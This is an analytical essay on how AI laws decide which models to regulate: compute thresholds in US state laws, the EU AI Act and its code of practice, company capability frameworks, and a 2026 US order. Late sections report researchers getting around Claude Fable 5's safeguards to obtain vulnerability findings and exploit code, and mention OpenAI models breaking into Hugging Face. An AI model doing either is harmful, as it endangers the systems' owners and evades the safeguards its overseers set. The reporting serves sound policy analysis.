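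New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the version signed in December 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute. It also applied to models distilled from them for more than $5 million in compute.

Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators would amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final act follows California's law on which models it covers. If so, the distillation clause has probably been removed, because California's law has none. The amendment also replaced the compute-based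 test for "large" developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the other two states' laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

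The states have thus settled on fairly similar duties, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems right, but the same reasoning counts against writing a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute, since a fixed number is a highly prescriptive rule.

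### Why count operations at all

Lawmakers keep choosing compute mainly because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it cheaply. Training costs also rise with compute, as Heim and Koessler point out, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

In their scheme, compute is only a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should give the regulator information and investigate the model, and the findings should determine which safeguards it needs. SB 53 follows this plan reasonably well. A company is covered if it trains a model with enough operations, and the larger covered companies must then define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explain how they will respond.

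Pistillo and Villalobos also defend compute thresholds, which they call "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and want to keep them by closing the loopholes.

If a compute threshold works as a first filter, later tests can correct it when it flags a harmless model, with only some effort wasted. But if it misses a dangerous model, nobody tests that model. A first filter should therefore be set low, with light duties attached. I think supporters of the American threshold have not fully accepted this implication of comparing it to a filter. The threshold was not set low, since no known model had crossed it fourteen months after the president announced it.

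### Ability that training compute does not show

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that it scored 70% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while the larger o1-preview scored 45%. o1-mini also did better in programming contests. It had less factual knowledge about the world, but programming ability is probably more relevant to a law on cyberattacks.

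Such models have since become normal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and longer inference. California's threshold counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference.

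Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can save up to about 90% of training compute by distilling or otherwise reusing an existing model, and 20% to 76% by adding parameters to a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to produce each answer can typically replace about 99% of the training compute. They warn that these figures are rough because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure the savings.

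Suppose, then, that three developers produce models that score the same on every test:

- The first trains a large model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- The second distils a large model into a smaller one with 2 × 10^25.
- The third trains a small model with 2 × 10^24 and lets it work several hundred times longer than usual on each request.

At the chip price used above, the three training runs would cost about $280 million, $28 million and $2.8 million.

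| Measure | Large run | Distillation | Longer inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Covered | Probably covered, because of its expected performance | Depends on how long the model may work during the benchmark |
| SB 1047, final version | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Covered | Covered, because the compute cost more than $5 million | Missed |
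| SB 53 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Covered | Probably missed | Missed |

The second developer may well be the same company as the first, since large developers often distil their own models. California would then already regulate the company, but would require it to publish a report only when it releases a frontier model. The company could release the distilled model without a report, even if both models were equally good at finding security holes.

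Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count to allow for these savings. If a regulator multiplied the distilled model's compute by ten, the total would be 2 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. This adjustment would be fairly easy to make, but ten is the top of their range, so it would also cover distilled models that had gained much less.

The proposal to consider inference compute is harder to apply. Customers often decide how long a model works on a request, and may do so months after training ends. A threshold that included inference would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that developers know in advance how much they will use.

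Longer inference costs money on every answer, which limits its use. A company with millions of users can't spend several hundred times the usual compute on each answer, but an attacker who needs one way into a hospital's network might be willing to pay for one very expensive answer. The gap in coverage therefore matters more for the rare, severe attacks that California's law is about than for harms that come from widespread everyday use.

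### Whether the line should rise or fall

The threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above 10^26 by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. By then, the "frontier model" category would include many models that are not at the frontier, and a state agency would have a large number of reports to review.

There are equally good reasons to raise the threshold and to lower it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold that kept pace with the largest training runs would have risen from 10^26 in October 2023 to 6.4 × 10^27 three years later. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes three estimates that imply this compute halves every six to eight months, although one is based on the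 price of running models, which isn't quite the same thing. If it halves every eight months, a threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would have fallen to about 4.4 × 10^24 over the same period.

The two thresholds are now more than a thousand times apart. The better choice depends on whether the law is meant to follow the leading models or to cover any model that can do a certain amount of harm. People worried about unknown abilities have reason to prefer a threshold that follows the leading models, because nobody has experience with models that strong. Those worried about bioweapons should prefer the fixed threshold, because a recipe is just as dangerous when it comes from a model two years behind the best.

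SB 53 combines the two aims. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, but the California Department of Technology must review the act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law.

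The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three, so the department will probably favour keeping a compute threshold, even if the number changes.

### Deciding which operations count

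California's law has one sentence on what to include in the total. It settles the treatment of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but developers near the line will have other questions:

- Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, partly on 5 trillion tokens from an older model with a trillion parameters. Writing those tokens took about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^25 in all. The total is over the line if this counts and under it if not.
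- Training runs sometimes fail. A developer might reach 8 × 10^25, find a fault, go back to a copy saved at 5 × 10^25 and finish at 9 × 10^25. It has then performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 of them shaped the finished model.
- With continual learning, a developer keeps training a model after release. A model that starts at 7 × 10^25 and gets another 2 × 10^24 every month crosses the line in its sixteenth month, when nothing in particular has happened to its abilities.
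- Chips can work with more or less precise numbers. An operation on two 4-bit numbers does less than one on two 16-bit numbers, but each counts as one operation.

Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical because compute grows so fast. If it grows fourfold a year, a 20% error equals less than two months of growth. This argument works well for the largest developers, who will be far above the threshold either way. It is weaker for companies that want to stay just below the threshold, since they can choose whichever method gives the lower total.

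They also advised regulators in 2024 to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in nearly all the cases they knew of. That advice now looks dated because of reinforcement learning. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run. Leaving out reinforcement learning would roughly halve Grok 4's total, so California's decision to include it was sensible.

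### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own software. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen data after the main training run and before reinforcement learning.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

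Whether compute is still a good proxy for capability depends on why the loss fell. If OpenAI used much more compute, the link between compute and loss is intact and the new models are further above the threshold. If it found better methods, 10^26 operations now produce a stronger model than they did a year ago, and more capable models will fall below the threshold. Both may be true. gw (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and ran several larger training runs in quick succession. If that is right, the fast decline in loss is partly a one-off.

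Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if they knew how much compute was used to train each model. California's law doesn't require developers to include that figure in the report they publish at release, even though it determines whether they have to publish the report. Developers could add it with almost no effort, though some would object that it helps competitors.

The slow years before 2026 arguably count against the proxy more than the fast year since. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A compute count that includes reinforcement learning would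 capture at least some of that difference.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss itself as a shared measure for safety standards, agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is closer to capability than compute is, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which an operation count ignores. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

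Loss is also easier to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, such as training on data that makes the model's predictions worse in a way that is hard to undo. They still favour a limit on loss as part of a wider scheme, provided competent auditors can read the training code and the data.

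## The EU AI Act, which regulates both uses and models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated AI by use. It covered "AI systems", meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission assumed that each system would have an intended purpose, so lawmakers could list the purposes that worried them.

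The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps this design for AI systems, which the European Commission sorts into four levels of risk:

- The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The 2021 proposal listed four, and there are now nine.
- High-risk uses carry heavy duties. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams and safety functions in products such as surgical robots.
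- Some systems have only transparency duties. A chatbot's developer must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, for example.
- All other systems have no duties. When the Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that these would be 85% of the total.

The high-risk list names eight areas, such as employment and border control, and specific uses within each. A system counts as high-risk only if it matches one of those uses, according to the European Commission's published answers to companies. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must manage its risks, check its training data, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, much as a manufacturer does for a lift or a medical device.

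### How models got their own tier

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for a think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft, explains how ChatGPT upset this plan. ChatGPT had no single intended purpose, so nobody could classify it using a list of uses. It also showed that one company might build a model and another the product that runs on it.

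Lawmakers could have made product sellers solely responsible. But companies building products said they couldn't answer for faults inside other companies' models, and model developers said the same about products they hadn't designed. Some lawmakers also thought certain risks came from the models themselves, however they were used.

The European Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules, which nearly ended the negotiations. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI and not in the technology, and they proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both start-ups that built large models, had lobbied against the rules.

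In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have some duties, mostly documentation, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. National authorities would supervise most AI systems, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise general-purpose models.

### Capability as the test, compute as the evidence

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. These criteria are only a guide, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech falls outside the category even if its training took more compute.

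The test for systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rules for applying it:

1. A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which technical tools such as benchmarks should establish.
2. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
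3. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The amount of compute is therefore evidence about capability, and it mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must show that it is weaker than the leading models, while the European Commission must show that a model below that threshold is just as strong as they are. As written, the first rule covers a strong model below the threshold even without a decision by the Commission. But the Commission says it doesn't expect developers below the threshold to notify it or follow the extra rules unless it has designated their model.

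California's law instead makes the operation count the legal test. A developer can't exempt a large model by showing that it is weak, and officials can't extend the law to a small model that is strong.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer can then contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, but under Article 52 it must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The duties that come with the classification apply while the Commission decides.

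A developer can't use a model's refusal of dangerous requests as evidence that the model is harmless. In the Commission's view, a well-guarded model still has systemic risk, though perhaps at an acceptable level. In the terms used for gene editing, the hazard triggers regulation, and safeguards matter only for the duties that follow. This seems right, because people often find ways around safeguards and can remove them from a model whose weights are public.

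When the Commission considers designating a model, it uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

| Criterion | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | How the developer made the model |
| Size or quality of the training data | How the developer made the model |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use | How the developer made the model |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | What the model can do |
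| Benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools | What the model can do |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | How widely people use it |
| Number of registered end users | How widely people use it |

The annex doesn't say how to weigh the criteria, and only the number of business users has a cut-off. This gives the Commission a lot of discretion, so the developer of a strong model below the compute threshold would struggle to predict whether it will be designated. The criteria on users have no equivalent in the American laws. They resemble the exposure factor that the US National Academies recommended for deciding which crops to test.

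### Two models that the threshold gets wrong

Suppose a company in late 2026 plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the Act's threshold of 10^25. The company knows this before training starts, so it has to notify the Commission, and the extra duties will apply.

The model will probably be much less capable than the leading models. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, it should be about as good as a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, it was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. The company could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and that argument should succeed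 under the definition in Article 3(64).

But almost every other developer just above the line should also succeed in a rebuttal, so success would not be exceptional. The definition and the rule on rebuttal were consistent in 2023, when outside estimates put only a few models, such as GPT-4, above 10^25, but they fit together less well each year. The Commission could accept rebuttals freely, but it would then be making companies apply for exemptions that it could grant to all of them by raising the threshold.

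R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a strong model that falls below the threshold. DeepSeek built it from its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a third of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added only about 5% more chip time. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American school mathematics exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available.

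R1 thus plausibly had high-impact capabilities when it came out, at least in mathematics and programming. It was weaker elsewhere and could not process images, and Article 3(64) doesn't specify how many of a model's abilities must match those of the most advanced models. The Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities didn't cover R1, so the Commission would have had to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The criteria based on user numbers would have been hard to apply, because anyone could download the weights without registering.

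The Commission does not appear to have designated R1 or any other model. R1 is also open-source, and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the ordinary documentation. DeepSeek would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and not until August 2027, because R1 came out before the rules on models applied. The full set of duties applies immediately to the weaker model in the first example.

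R1 is now far behind the best models and would probably not meet the test. The test is relative, so an unchanged model can stop counting as having high-impact capabilities because competitors have improved. Like a compute threshold that follows the leading models, this test suits concerns about unknown abilities better than concerns about bioweapons.

### What developers of these models must do

The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from any of these duties.

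A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so a start-up that did this would have no duties as a model developer, just as in California.

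Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily exempt them from the rules. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as putting a model on the market if the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Early signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security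 chapter.

That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code gives most attention to these four risks, but signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so Maldonado slightly overstates the case in writing that the code narrows systemic risk to the four. For each risk, the company defines levels by what the model can do, and decides in advance which level would be unacceptable and which safeguards each level needs. It then tests the model and reports the results to the AI Office. Compute thus brings a company under the rules, and measured capability largely determines what it has to do. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

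The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Another part covers who inside the company is responsible for a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, roles familiar from other safety-critical industries.

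### The position in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and the Commission feared that complying without them would raise companies' costs. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

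| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Enforcement of the rules on models | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
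| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

Lawmakers added the rules for models late, and three large governments opposed them. Those rules are now enforceable, while the rules for high-risk systems, which were central to the 2021 proposal, are not.

The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such developers.

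The office may not have enough staff. The new enforcement team has 38 people (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

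The Commission hadn't changed the compute threshold of 10^25 as of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't seem to have published one yet, or any decision on a rebuttal. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models developers have notified, whether anybody has contested a classification, or how strictly the Commission interprets "exceptionally".

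### Two sets of rules for one product

Once the high-risk rules apply, a recruitment tool that runs on a general-purpose model will fall under both the Act's rules on models and its rules on uses. The model's developer must document the model and may also have to test it, and the tool's developer must put the tool through a conformity assessment. A company that makes both must do all of this and also comply with data protection law.

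The usual defence of regulating both models and uses is that only the model's developer knows how the model was trained, and only the tool's developer knows what questions the tool will send to the model about job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role, so a company that makes both the model and the tool should have fewer regulators to deal with, though this doesn't reduce the number of duties it has.

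Critics disagree about whether to drop the Act's rules on uses or its rules on models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments mostly gave the Commission more time. This is a fair description of the delay, since it postpones the duties without making them lighter. It will be easier to judge whether the duties are excessive once companies have had to comply with them.

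*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) favours regulating uses over regulating models. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and these uses raise quite different concerns. They have mostly technical features in common, such as the model's size and training compute, so a rule on the model ends up broad but "shallow in substance". The paper therefore recommends relying on technical proxies sparingly.

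They are right about harms such as biased hiring, where you can't learn much about what an employer's tool will do by testing the model alone. Their argument is less convincing for the risks in the code of practice. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not declare that purpose or carry out a conformity assessment, and a thief who copies the model's weights isn't using a product. The model's developer may be the only company able to prevent such harm.

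### A relative test with a fixed number

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to help local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by the following April, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

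American lawmakers have good reasons both to raise their compute threshold and to lower it, but the EU's definition supports only raising it. If the test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, the threshold should follow the compute needed to train those models. Better methods have partly offset the growth in training runs, but the compute needed has still risen, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is now too low for its definition.

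Supporters of the present system can reply that the Commission can fix this without a new law. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold when necessary, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object within a few months. California's technology department has no such power, although the Commission's power has made no difference so far.

A low threshold also does less harm if developers can contest it. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Commission can add a model more easily than a developer can remove one, which suggests that lawmakers worried more about missing dangerous models than about catching harmless ones. That priority is reasonable for a first filter, but the duties are substantial, and developers face all of them as soon as their model crosses the threshold.

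Developers have to document their compute, so the AI Office could instead set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest training run it knows of. The threshold would then rise as the largest training runs grew. But a company planning a model might not know what the threshold would be when training finished, and would lose some of the predictability that makes compute attractive as a measure.

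### Systems with no intended use

The high-risk categories still depend on a system's intended purpose. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because somebody could use it to rank job applicants. If a recruitment agency does use it that way, the agency may count as the provider of a new high-risk system and take on a developer's duties, including the conformity assessment. A small agency is unlikely to know this and would struggle to carry out the assessment.

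AI agents make the problem harder because they carry out series of actions with little supervision. Suppose a manager tells an agent to deal with a full inbox, and it turns down three job applicants, although nobody sold it or set it up for hiring. Meyers and colleagues conclude that such agents fit neither the Act's high-risk category nor its category for models, and that much of the risk depends on how people deploy them.

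The European Commission, which calls its thinking on agents preliminary, replies that the existing definitions already cover them, since an agent is normally an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it. The bans and transparency duties apply to agents, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can help justify designating the model under Annex XIII. These points are correct, but they don't settle whether the agent in the example is a high-risk system, or who should have checked it for bias before it rejected anyone.

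The Act has a related gap in reporting. Meyers and colleagues note that if a product outside the high-risk list contributes to someone's death, and it runs on a model without systemic risk, the Act doesn't require the model's developer to report the death. The company that sold the product may have to tell the authorities under general product-safety rules, but it doesn't have to tell the developer, who may be supplying the same model to hundreds of other companies.

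## Capability tests as the trigger: the US order of June 2026 and company safety frameworks

Large AI companies set their own capability thresholds before any law required it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists three companies that had published policies containing such thresholds by then: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will have in place by the time a model has those capabilities. California's law and the EU's code of practice now call for similar policies from the largest developers, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

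### How a company threshold works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds in three areas. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people |
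| Cyberattack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities on its own | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress about five times faster for several months |

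These thresholds are descriptions, so someone has to decide whether test results match them. For biology, OpenAI starts with automated tests, such as questions about laboratory problems that trouble working virologists. It can then use slower methods, in which experts probe the model or novices attempt a task with and without its help. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

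In July 2025 OpenAI had to make this decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High in biology anyway, and added safeguards such as automated monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology. That seems a sensible response to an unclear result, but a less cautious company could have seen the same test results and added no safeguards.

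OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. The 2023 version covered persuasion, which the 2025 version left to the company's other policies. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. A company might reasonably want that option, but it lets the least careful developer influence other companies' safeguards.

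### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. They consider compute thresholds suitable only as a first filter. Risk thresholds state how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. No AI company had a limit like that when Koessler and colleagues wrote.

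They would like companies to decide on an acceptable risk, work out which capability would exceed it, and then use that capability as the threshold in everyday decisions. Some invented numbers show how this might go. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A new model would raise the chance to 1 in 10,000 for anyone who could get its help. If all 200 could, the expected number of successes would rise by

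200 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.018 a year

or about one extra success every 56 years. If the acceptable increase is 0.01 a year, the model needs safeguards. Safeguards that stop four out of five of these people would cut the increase to 0.0036. But if 600 people were trying, the same safeguards would leave an increase of 0.0108, which is over the limit.

Nobody knows these numbers well. Koessler and colleagues therefore don't want a risk estimate alone to settle a decision, and they warn that a company with a limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates. The calculation is still useful because every capability threshold contains assumptions about attackers and safeguards, even if nobody has written them down. Without it, a company could unknowingly set its biology threshold at a much higher level of risk than its cyberattack threshold. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies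 mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely this was, which can make thresholds too strict.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the federal government its own capability trigger, limited to cyberattack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

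The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, which may still be under development, counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping organisations such as power companies and hospitals strengthen their defences.

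The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before its public release. The period was 90 days in a May draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

If the tests are good, a capability trigger can catch the distilled models and small, slow-working models that the compute thresholds in state law miss. But the order would not cover a model that could help somebody make a pathogen if that model were poor at cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service says the order could also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the secret criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

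### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much older kind of power against Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave a small number of organisations Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

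On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched the models off for everybody because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

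If those tests are right, a rule based on the ability in Amazon's report would have covered many models already on sale, yet the government restricted only two. Anthropic had an interest in the tests showing this. Officials may have worried that a method that got past the safeguards once could later unlock skills the other models lacked. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so it's hard to judge whether the restriction was reasonable.

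The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department cited. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

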